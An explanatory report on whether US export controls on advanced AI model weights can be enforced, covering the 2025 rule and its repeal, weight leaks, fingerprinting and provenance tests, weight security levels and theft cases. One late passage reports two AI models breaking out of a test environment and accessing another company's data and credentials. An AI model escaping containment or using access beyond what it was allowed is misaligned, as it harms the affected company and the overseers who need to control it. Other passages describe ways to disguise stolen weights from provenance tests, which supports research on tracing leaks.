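# Can export controls on AI model weights be enforced?

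## What the weight control covered and what enforcing it would involve

Export controls are laws that determine which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. In January 2025 the United States extended its controls to the weights of the most advanced artificial intelligence models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use items, added the measure to its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the measure, and in November 2026 it removed the measure from the regulations. People still disagree about whether such a control can work.

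### Weights, exports and licences

Training an AI model adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the training data. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture (the plan of its calculations) and the software that carries out those calculations can run the model on any sufficiently powerful computers without the developer's help. The weights are stored as ordinary files.

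Some developers publish their weights, and anyone may download the resulting open-weight model. Others keep the weights private and sell access to a closed-weight model through an application programming interface, or API. The customer sends a request over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The American control concerned possession of the weights. BIS's guidelines for approved data centres abroad expressly left API access unrestricted unless the government imposed equivalent limits on computers inside the United States.

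Under the EAR, sending an item out of the United States is an export, even if it is sent electronically. A company that uploads weights from California to a server in Frankfurt has exported them. The regulations also cover re-exports, such as copying the weights from Frankfurt to Singapore, and in-country transfers, such as handing them to a new user within Germany. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to that person's country.

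An export licence is the government's permission for such a transaction. The regulations also contain licence exceptions, which a company may use without applying if it meets the conditions. Each controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and this number determines which destinations require a licence and how officials will judge an application.

### The scope of ECCN 4E091

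The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) created ECCN 4E091 for model weights in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips. According to its preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule also controlled models because American intelligence agencies had assessed that they could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful offensive cyber operations and assist mass surveillance.

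The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) summarised the covered items as closed-weight models trained using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computational operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The count is a stand-in for capability, with the advantage that a developer can calculate it without testing the model.

A second condition tied the threshold to the best published model. Under the regulatory text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, BIS did not control a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match that published model on widely used benchmarks. For example, if someone released an open-weight model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer be controlled, even though it was still above the original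 threshold. Any developer in the world, including a Chinese one, could therefore shrink the American control by publishing a good enough model, because the control protected only a lead over public models.

The licensing provisions name no model, so they do not show whether BIS believed in January 2025 that any existing model already met the threshold. Developers were to classify their own models, and could ask BIS to confirm that a model fell below the moving threshold. The provision on those requests refers to an "average" of benchmarks and the note on licence review to an "aggregate", but neither lists the benchmarks. A developer and BIS could have disagreed about how to classify a model near the threshold before anyone had exported it.

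BIS required a licence to export weights above the threshold to any destination, but eased the requirement for the United States itself and eighteen other countries, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Whether a recipient qualified depended mainly on where it or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters.

| Who would receive the weights | Treatment under the 2025 rule |
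|---|---|
| A company headquartered in a listed country, at a site outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China | No application needed, if the site met the rule's storage conditions |
| The same company, at a site in China, Macau or another embargoed country | Licence required |
| A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in any other country, wherever the site | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
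| A foreign national in a permanent regular job at a company headquartered in a listed country | No licence |
| The public, when the developer chooses to publish | No licence |
| A customer who uses the model through an API | No licence, since the customer never receives the weights |

Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it. The presumption applied far beyond America's adversaries. An Indian bank or a Brazilian cloud company that wanted its own copy of a covered model faced the same presumption as a firm in Shanghai, and so did a London subsidiary with an Indian parent. But a French company could have kept the weights in Brazil without applying for a licence, if the data centre was suitable.

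Without an exemption for employees, the worldwide requirement would have forced an American laboratory to get permission before letting a foreign engineer on its own staff work with the weights. BIS waived the deemed-export requirement for permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the listed countries, whatever the employee's nationality. The waiver did not cover short-term contractors or visiting researchers. Because no licensing officer would review permanent employees' access, protection against disloyal insiders among them had to come from the company's own security and from other laws.

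BIS also claimed authority over weights that had never been in the United States, through a foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to things made abroad with American technology. A model above the threshold was subject to the EAR if it came from a data centre abroad that used chips or computers that were of the controlled types and themselves subject to the EAR. The rule called the data centre a "plant" and treated the weights as its product. Under a note to the rule, foreign-made weights remained subject to the licence requirement after further training, and after quantisation, which shrinks the file by storing the numbers at lower precision.

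### From publication to repeal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it was published, but nobody had to comply immediately. Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date and 15 January 2026 for certain provisions. The storage conditions had the later date. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind and replace the rule, and BIS said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime.

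The Commerce Department's press release did not repeal the regulation. That same month, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) headed part of its advice to clients "Rule Currently in Effect". In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren formally asked the head of the GAO to rule on the press release's legal status. After her request, another law firm, Pillsbury, wrote that companies were left to make risk-based decisions about compliance. The weight control remained in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months.

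The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the weight control in a rule that was mostly about foreign companies' remote use of American chips. The rule was published and took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that it removed ECCN 4E091, the foreign direct product rule for weights, and the licence exception for companies from the listed countries. The Bureau wrote in the text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

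BIS punished nobody under the control on weights. Companies' conduct between January and May 2025 can't show how the industry would have behaved under an enforced requirement, because the government had stopped backing the control by the date compliance was due. Evidence about whether it could have worked has to come from related cases, such as data centre security, older controls on electronic transfers, and the letters that the Commerce Department sent to the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026.

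### Four tasks of enforcement

Enforcing a control on weights can involve four tasks: preventing a forbidden transfer, detecting one that has happened, identifying who was responsible, and punishing that person or organisation. People who say that such a control can or cannot be enforced often have different tasks in mind.

Weights differ from chips most clearly in how illegal exports can be prevented. Carriers handle chip shipments and customs officers can inspect them, but neither sees a file cross a network. BIS therefore made the companies that produce or hold the weights responsible for prevention. Developers had to seek licences, and hosts had to secure their sites. BIS also warned cloud companies that if they helped train a covered model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed countries, they should ask whether the customer intended to export the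 trained model, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that failed to ask risked aiding and abetting a violation.

Older advice was more permissive than that warning. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier position that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, since the provider ships or transmits nothing to the user. But a provider can transmit finished weights, so BIS could hold the cloud company responsible for any weights it sent out at the end of a job without regulating the rental of computers.

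Detection is harder for weights than for goods, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and a stock-take finds nothing missing. Even lawful transfers would have been only partly visible to the government. Under the exception for companies from the listed countries, AGORA's text required an exporter of chips to obtain a certificate from the recipient and, for large totals, to send it to BIS before the first shipment. Both duties applied only to hardware. An exporter of weights had to keep records of its use of the exception, but the exception did not require it to tell BIS about a transfer. Officials would have had to ask for the records, or rely on a tip, a company's own report of a breach, or the appearance abroad of a model that closely resembled a controlled one.

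If such a model does appear, an investigator has to show that it descends from the controlled weights. A model fingerprint, which is a feature of the weights or of the model's behaviour that survives copying and can reveal its origin, would help with this. The note on fine-tuning and quantisation settled a legal question about altered foreign-made weights, but it was no use for proving that one file came from another. Proof of descent also doesn't identify the culprit. The copy might have come from an employee, a customer with a lawful copy, or an intruder at the developer or the cloud provider, and the case against each would rest more on access logs and testimony than on the model itself.

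BIS could punish only violators within its reach. It had considerable power over the operators of approved data centres, because it could revoke their status, deny them chips or export licences, and seek other penalties under American law. These penalties would matter to a company whose business depends on American chips. BIS could not use revocation against a foreign intelligence service that stole the weights, because the service would hold no approval.

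The tasks can succeed or fail separately. A careful company may refuse an unlicensed transfer even when the chance of getting caught is small, because its lawyers will not approve it and its staff might report it. Penalties deter someone willing to cheat only to the extent that they believe the transfer would be both detected and traced to them.

### Three meanings of "cannot be enforced"

The phrase covers at least three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

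The escape claim is that some copies will get out whatever the government does. This claim about prevention asserts little, since a single confirmed theft of controlled weights would prove it. Such a theft would not establish how many models escape, how soon after training, or who obtains them.

The delay claim is that a control does not delay rivals for a useful length of time. Testing this means comparing when a rival obtains an ability under the control with when it would have done so anyway. A rival could close the gap by stealing weights, training its own model, or using distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities. The moving threshold in the 2025 rule suggests how much delay the control needed to provide, since BIS no longer sought to control a set of weights once public models had caught up. A stolen copy therefore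 gives away the time left until an equal model is free to download, which is the whole lead if the theft happens on the day training ends.

The compliance claim is that lawful holders will ignore the rule or quietly work around it. If true, this would be the most damaging of the three claims for a control built like ECCN 4E091, because the government left nearly all of the prevention to those holders. Companies' behaviour under other export controls is also more directly relevant to this claim than to the other two. The holders are identifiable companies, and many have staff, customers and assets in the United States.

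None of these claims entails the others. A control may leak and still delay a rival by a year. It might also cause no delay even if every lawful holder complies fully, because a foreign laboratory trains an equivalent model of its own in the same month.

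## The argument that weights are easy to copy and hard to trace

Critics of the weight control start from the fact that files are easier to move and copy than machines. Someone who wants a thousand controlled chips in Shenzhen has to buy them all and get them past a port, but a controlled model only has to be sent there once. Anyone who receives a copy can then make more at almost no cost.

Chip smugglers also leave evidence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips under false shipping papers before the US Justice Department dismantled it in 2025. Investigators can examine records and search for the chips, and seizing the chips deprives the smuggler of them. Seizing a drive of stolen weights achieves much less, because the thief may have another copy.

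On this view, therefore, a control on weights has to work every time. A buyer who receives only one chip shipment in ten has a tenth of what it wanted, but a single successful attempt to copy the weights gives it the entire model, and later enforcement cannot undo that. Every site that stores a copy has to stay secure for as long as the model is worth stealing.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that export controls on hardware have worked reasonably well because the objects are material and traceable. The American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed, he writes, because people could copy the code. He concludes that open-weight models "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", and that governments should build their controls into the chips that run the models. He also expects restrictions to push users towards informal channels and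 foreign providers, where officials can see less of what users do.

The comparison with encryption software fits the open-weight models Gomes is writing about better than the models BIS tried to control. Developers of open-weight models want people to download them. ECCN 4E091 covered only closed weights, which developers have a commercial reason to keep secret even without a legal requirement. Encryption software is also far easier for an outsider to recreate than a trained model, because a competent programmer can write it from a published description of the algorithm. A paper about a model isn't enough to reproduce its weights, so an outsider has to get the file or pay for a training run.

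Gomes grants that export controls "can reduce real risks" in some contexts, especially where a model has extreme capabilities. His analogy is good support for the view that weights spread like other software once they are out, but much weaker support for the view that they get out as easily as other software does.

### How long a copy takes to send

Weights are very large files by everyday standards, and one might hope that size alone would slow a thief. Many developers of closed models don't disclose how large theirs are, but a realistic calculation can use Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for a Chinese model whose weights anyone has been able to download since July 2026. The card gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.

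If each parameter takes up one byte, the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits. Transferring them takes about 6.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or about 37 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

Developers have some choice over the number of bits per parameter. They often work with 16 and then quantise the model to 8 or 4. The table shows the effect for a model of K3's size.

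| Storage | File size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 5.6 terabytes | 12.4 hours | 75 minutes |
| 8 bits per parameter | 2.8 terabytes | 6.2 hours | 37 minutes |
| 4 bits per parameter | 1.4 terabytes | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |
| K3 as published | 1.56 terabytes | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |

The 8-bit row is hypothetical for K3, because Moonshot AI trained the model to work with 4-bit weights and released it in that form. The software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. This is slightly more than the simple calculation predicts because the 4-bit format also stores scaling factors for groups of weights, and probably because some parts of the model are stored at higher precision.

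Compressing the weights from eight bits to four saves a thief about three hours on the slower line and about 18 minutes on the faster one. That could matter to someone racing a security team, but it doesn't determine whether the theft is possible. The compression may also cause some loss of accuracy if the developer did not train the model for 4-bit use.

These times assume that the thief can use the connection's full capacity and that nobody interrupts the transfer. A data centre that limits outgoing data can lengthen the transfer from hours to weeks or more. A thief could also bypass the network by copying the 1.56-terabyte file onto a pocket-sized portable drive.

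### Two models that leaked

The largest version of Meta's LLaMA had 65 billion parameters. At two bytes each, that makes 130 gigabytes, which takes about 17 minutes to copy at 1 gigabit a second. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the files on BitTorrent, a system that lets users send pieces of a file directly to each other. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

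Meta could learn of the leak without investigating. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that the poster used the name "llamanon". Someone then proposed adding the link to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to "save bandwidth".

Copies spread faster than Meta could remove them. *Runaway LLaMA* describes users promptly putting the model on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing AI models. Meta responded with takedown requests. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero publicly announced one such request and asked both sides to comment. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against llama-dl, a project for downloading the weights. GitHub applied the notice to the original repository and other users' copies of it, 403 in total.

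Such notices work on companies that respond to legal letters, but they do little about BitTorrent, where the file sits on the computers of the people sharing it. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* found the model easy to download through various torrents within days. In a June letter to Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that anyone in the world could now have LLaMA "without monitoring or oversight" and asked what Meta had done to track the copies and their uses.

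Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all". He said the model was still relatively closed to the general public, but malicious users could get it if they looked.

Analytics India Magazine claims that the leaker left a unique identifier in the files, which Meta had put there to trace leaks, and that Meta had still taken no action several days later. Vice and CyberScoop do not mention an identifier, so the claim is uncertain. None of the three reports that anyone was punished, and the senators' letter does not name the leaker.

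The leak from Mistral, a French AI company, followed a similar course. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* describes how outsiders worked out where it came from. According to the upload page, the model took input in the same format as Mistral's models. Its test scores were unusually high for a model that anyone could download, and one machine learning scientist wondered publicly whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

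Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the guess. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and said the leaked copy was a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. A watermark is a hidden mark that a developer adds so it can recognise its own work. Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used the watermark to identify the customer.

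Mistral made no visible attempt to get the files back. Mensch commented under the upload that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported no sign of a plan to remove the model. By then, someone had posted an unquantised conversion of it. Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder reported any punishment for the employee or the customer.

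Both cases are strong evidence that a developer cannot recall weights once the public has them. They are weaker evidence about how often closely guarded weights leak, because Meta had sent LLaMA to outside researchers and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed its old model "quite openly". The miqu leak is still relevant to the 2025 rule because the leaker worked for a customer that held the weights lawfully. A control like ECCN 4E091 relies on such customers, and one employee can defeat a customer's honest efforts to comply.

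Known leaks are also a biased sample. The public learned about the LLaMA and miqu leaks because someone published the files. An intelligence service that copied a model for its own use would not publish it, so known leaks provide almost no information about thefts of that kind.

### How investigators recognise a copy

In the miqu case, outsiders made a lucky guess and the developer had a reason to confirm it. An investigator needs better proof to penalise a company that denies everything, and researchers have developed two ways to get it. A developer can plant a fingerprint in the weights in advance, or an investigator can look for features that ordinary training left in them.

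A developer can fingerprint a model by training it to give a fixed, otherwise unlikely answer to each of several secret prompts. If a suspected copy appears later, the developer tries the same prompts on it. An unrelated model is unlikely to produce the planted answers. Researchers measure how well the fingerprint has lasted by the share of secret prompts that still produce the planted answer.

A thief who discovers the prompts can train the model to stop responding to them, so the trigger has to be hard to find. *CTCC* (2025) describes a trigger that depends on how several turns of a conversation relate to one another, so that no single message sets it off. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) aims to reduce the work of marking many copies by generating the necessary weight changes from a written description. An exporter could use this method to put a different mark in each customer's copy. The exporter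 could then trace a leaked file to a particular customer, though not to the person there who leaked it. The marks would not help trace an unmarked copy stolen from the developer's own servers.

The other approach can work even if the developer planted nothing. Before training begins, a developer fills the weights with random numbers. Two companies that train separately start from different random numbers, so their finished weights do not resemble each other, even if they trained on similar text. Someone who fine-tunes a stolen copy starts from the original's finished weights, and the result usually stays close to them.

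*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test based on this fact. The test estimates how unlikely the similarity between two models would be if they came from independent random starting points. The investigator first measures how closely the two sets of weights match, then creates alternative versions of one model that would have been just as likely if the models were unrelated. For example, the investigator can shuffle the internal units in one layer of the network, along with their connections, because the units have no natural order. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged but breaks any unit-by-unit match with another model.

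Suppose the investigator makes 999 shuffled versions, and the real pair matches more closely than any of them. If the models were unrelated, all 1,000 versions would be equally likely to match best, so the chance of this result, called the p-value, would be 1 in 1,000. *Independence Tests for Language Models* gives exact p-values that hold whatever data either developer used. AI companies train on many of the same web pages, so a suspect could otherwise blame the resemblance on shared data.

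A thief who expects such a test can disguise the copy, for example by rearranging its units or changing its architecture. The same researchers designed another test for these cases. It compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text, and tries to match the units of one model with those of the other. It can also show which components two models share. The researchers could not prove that the test's p-values are exact, but in their experiments the p-values behaved as if they were, and the test reliably picked out related models.

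### Testing without the suspect's weights

Both of those tests require the weights of both models, so they can be run if the suspect has published its model but not if it offers only an API. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore presents a test that uses only the models' answers. The investigator sends the same random prompts to both models and counts how often they produce the same next token, which is a word or part of a word.

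Unrelated models also agree often, because many sentences have one obvious continuation. The method therefore needs control models, which are unrelated to the original but do similar work. For a French-language model that writes Python, suitable controls would include other French-language models and other models that write Python.

Suppose the original and the suspect agree on 620 of 1,000 prompts, while the best-matching control agrees with the original on 500. The difference is about 5.4 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million attempts. With the same percentages but only 100 prompts, the difference is 1.7 standard errors, and chance would produce it about four times in a hundred. An investigator with an ordinary account could easily send a thousand prompts, unless the company noticed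 and closed the account.

Matching answers don't conclusively prove that someone copied the weights, because a model that a rival distilled from the original might also match it more often than the control models do. The weight-based tests handle this case better, since they count a rival's model as independent if it was trained from its own random initial weights.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, looked for prompts that are more revealing than random ones. Prompt injection is the use of specially written text to make a model do something its operator did not intend. The researchers searched for prompts that push the original model towards consistent choices between tokens, then checked whether a suspect model made the same choices. They tested this on five base models and about 700 variants produced by further training or quantisation. The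 test caught most of the real descendants (a high true positive rate) and hardly ever flagged an unrelated model (a false positive rate near zero).

A false-positive rate near zero is good enough when an investigator already has one suspect, but searching the whole internet for leaked copies requires an even lower rate. Gomes notes that Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025. If a test wrongly flagged one unrelated model in a thousand, searching that site would produce about 2,000 false accusations, and the investigator would need a stricter test to sort them out.

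*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a method that can work with even less, just a body of text that somebody may have produced with the model. It relies on the order of the model's training documents, which developers normally shuffle at random. Models tend to memorize recent documents better than earlier ones. If a suspect model, or the text it produced, shows stronger memorization of documents that came late in the original's training, coincidence is a poor explanation, because no independent developer would have used the same random order.

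This test also gives exact p-values, but it requires either a great deal of text from the suspect or the retraining of several language models. The developer must also reveal part of its training record for outsiders to check the result, and it may not want to for copyright or competitive reasons. The researchers suggest disclosing only a portion, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

### Fingerprints on altered copies

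A thief will often change a stolen model to hide its origin or make it more useful. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the changes that a good fingerprint should withstand. They include fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning (removing weights or structures that contribute little) and merging (combining the weights of two or more models into one).

Planted marks have done fairly well in these tests. The marks in *Prompt2Fingerprint* still worked after quantisation, and most models kept them after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. *CTCC* reports good resistance to merging. The researchers also fine-tuned their marked models on three collections of instructions, the largest with 52,000 examples.

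Merging a marked model with another model is a demanding test because it dilutes the mark. The test design in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) varies the marked model's share of the mixture from 90 per cent down to 10. A thief who diluted a stolen model to 10 per cent would probably also lose much of the ability that made it worth stealing.

How well a found fingerprint links an altered model to its source depends heavily on what the investigator measures. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several methods on a scale where a score near 1 means that the altered model still closely resembles its source. Scores from PCS and ICS, two methods that compare the weights directly, fell considerably on some extensively fine-tuned models. After pruning, PCS found almost no resemblance, and ICS never scored above 0.58. Two other methods, REEF and CREF, did better after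 pruning, although their scores varied considerably from model to model. The paper's proposed method, TrFP, scored close to 1 on every fine-tuned model. Researchers tend to choose tests that suit their own method, so TrFP might score lower in an independent trial.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different feature, the pattern of internal activity that appears when a model refuses a harmful request. In an experiment with 76 derived models, the researchers identified the source model with high accuracy, and the pattern stayed similar through fine-tuning, quantisation and merging. But it was vulnerable to attacks that remove a model's safety training. This is a problem for export control because anyone who stole a model for the weapons work or cyber attacks that BIS feared would want to remove its refusals first.

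Another reason for caution about all these results is that academic researchers mostly test small models and the kinds of alterations that ordinary users make. The models in *From Bits to Beliefs* have roughly three to eight billion parameters, so K3 is at least 350 times as large. Few experiments show what happens when a government's engineers spend months trying to disguise a copy of a frontier model.

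### Copies that run in private

All of these methods require a suspect model's weights, access to its answers, or at least some text that it may have written. A company that publishes a model or sells access to one necessarily gives the public one of these, and its competitors can run the tests as easily as a government can. Building an international business on stolen weights would therefore be risky, particularly for a company that needs American chips or customers.

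An investigator cannot test a copy that is used only in private. A military laboratory could run a stolen model on a network with no outside connection and use it to look for flaws in other countries' software. Even if the developer had planted an excellent fingerprint, nobody outside the laboratory could send the secret prompts that reveal it. If some of the model's text leaked, an investigator would still have to suspect where it came from and collect enough of it to test.

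Copied weights are therefore hard to trace only if whoever holds them keeps them private instead of publishing or selling them. This weakens the case for controls, because foreign militaries and intelligence services are well able to keep a copy private. The best chance of catching them is during the theft, through access logs or an unusual data transfer, or later through an informant.

If nobody detects the copying, the government may not know that the control has failed. BIS could keep refusing the weights to an Indian bank for a year while a hostile intelligence service was already running them.

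## The argument that thieves will take the weights anyway

A licence requirement only restrains people who apply for licences, and a foreign intelligence service that intends to steal weights will not apply. Critics therefore say that export controls on weights obstruct buyers who were of little concern and do nothing to stop theft.

A capable state can probably steal the weights of a leading model if it tries hard enough. But the policy conclusion, that a licence requirement therefore achieves nothing, doesn't follow so easily from this claim about security.

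### Attackers and security levels

Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study published by RAND, an American research organisation. It is based partly on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of companies that build the most advanced models and six government specialists in information security. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL). A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers up to OC3.

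| Class | Roughly equivalent to | Typical attackers | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but better access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
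| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | SL5 |

Theft can look cheap to a government compared with training. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while an OC4 operation costs at most $10 million. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

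Nevo and colleagues list 38 possible routes to a model's weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, AI-specific attacks, nontrivial access to data or networks, unauthorised physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence. A developer that has dealt with one category can still lose the weights through another. Experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, and judged that about a dozen were open to states but probably not to anyone else. However, the scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only SL1 security, so they are a poor guide to the risk for a well-defended laboratory.

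### The levels developers have reached

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. Developing and deploying the missing measures might take, for example, five years, so developers who started at once might finish in 2029. RAND was unsure that developers would start without prompting.

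The interviewed experts disagreed sharply about defending against the most capable attackers (OC5). Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Critics who call theft inevitable agree with the most pessimistic of these experts. They may be right, but there are no measurements to settle the question.

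Two years later, developers were still planning for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with frontier laboratories and government partners, is the first revision of a standard for that level. It focuses on work that must start years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware, and some of its requirements differ significantly from current practice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still describes securing weights against top-tier adversaries as "one of the hardest problems in AI security".

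There has probably been more progress at the lower levels. In 2024 RAND listed several urgent measures, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. A developer could put most of them in place within about a year, but frontier developers had not yet done so comprehensively. In July 2026 RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the framework from weights to the research ideas behind a model, which are harder to protect because they are scattered across code, documents and people's memories. Even so, RAND thought that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures. This view is tentative because it is based on a comparison with industry practice, not an inspection.

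Outsiders can't check a particular developer's security level. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that the laboratories' actual levels were not public and that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become less common. A developer that allowed this would not meet even SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers and off local devices.

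### The Linwei Ding case

The theft with the fullest public record involved a Google employee, Linwei Ding, a Chinese national hired as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files contained trade secrets about the machines that train and run large models, including Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The reports of the case do not mention model weights.

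While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a November 2023 Zhisuan document that claimed experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's Google badge during his trips to China so that he would appear to be at the office. In December 2023, about a year and a half after the first upload and less than two weeks before he left Google, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

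In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year less one day in prison for the trade secret offences, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" (quoted in Mint).

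MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. The Justice Department is also appealing, to have the espionage counts reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus is a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. China's commerce ministry objected and said that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

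The case is good evidence that an insider can spend months taking valuable secrets from a large company with plenty of money for security. It is weaker evidence about weights, because Ding copied documents, whereas the weights of a leading model can take up terabytes. RAND expected their size to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, and noted that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full set of weights. A developer can therefore let many engineers use a model but very few copy it.

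### Other thefts and intrusions

The weights of leading models have leaked before, but the LLaMA and miqu leaks both came through outsiders the developer had given the model to. Other known incidents at AI companies involved assets other than weights.

Some of the thefts are older than today's models. RAND's examples of breaches at well-defended organisations include an operation, first reported in 2010, in which hackers obtained trade secrets from Google and other American companies. Another is the theft of Microsoft source code by a group called Lapsus$, which Microsoft confirmed in 2022. Google and Microsoft now develop advanced AI, but neither incident involved the weights of a frontier model.

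In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that someone had gained access to its internal data sets and company credentials. OpenAI then announced that the intruders were two of its own models, which had broken out of a closed test environment. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong* does not mention any theft of frontier weights. But the incident raises a problem for RAND's classes of attacker, which are based on the number of skilled people an operation needs. If AI systems can do much of the hacking, a small group may manage an operation that would have taken 100 specialists in 2024.

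Two months later, American security agencies accused six AI firms based in China of extracting abilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through large-scale distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the firms used their access to the models, so they did not need a copy of the weights.

No one has publicly confirmed in any of these cases that a spy or hacker stole the weights of a leading closed model. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a company may not notice a theft or may prefer to keep quiet about it. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

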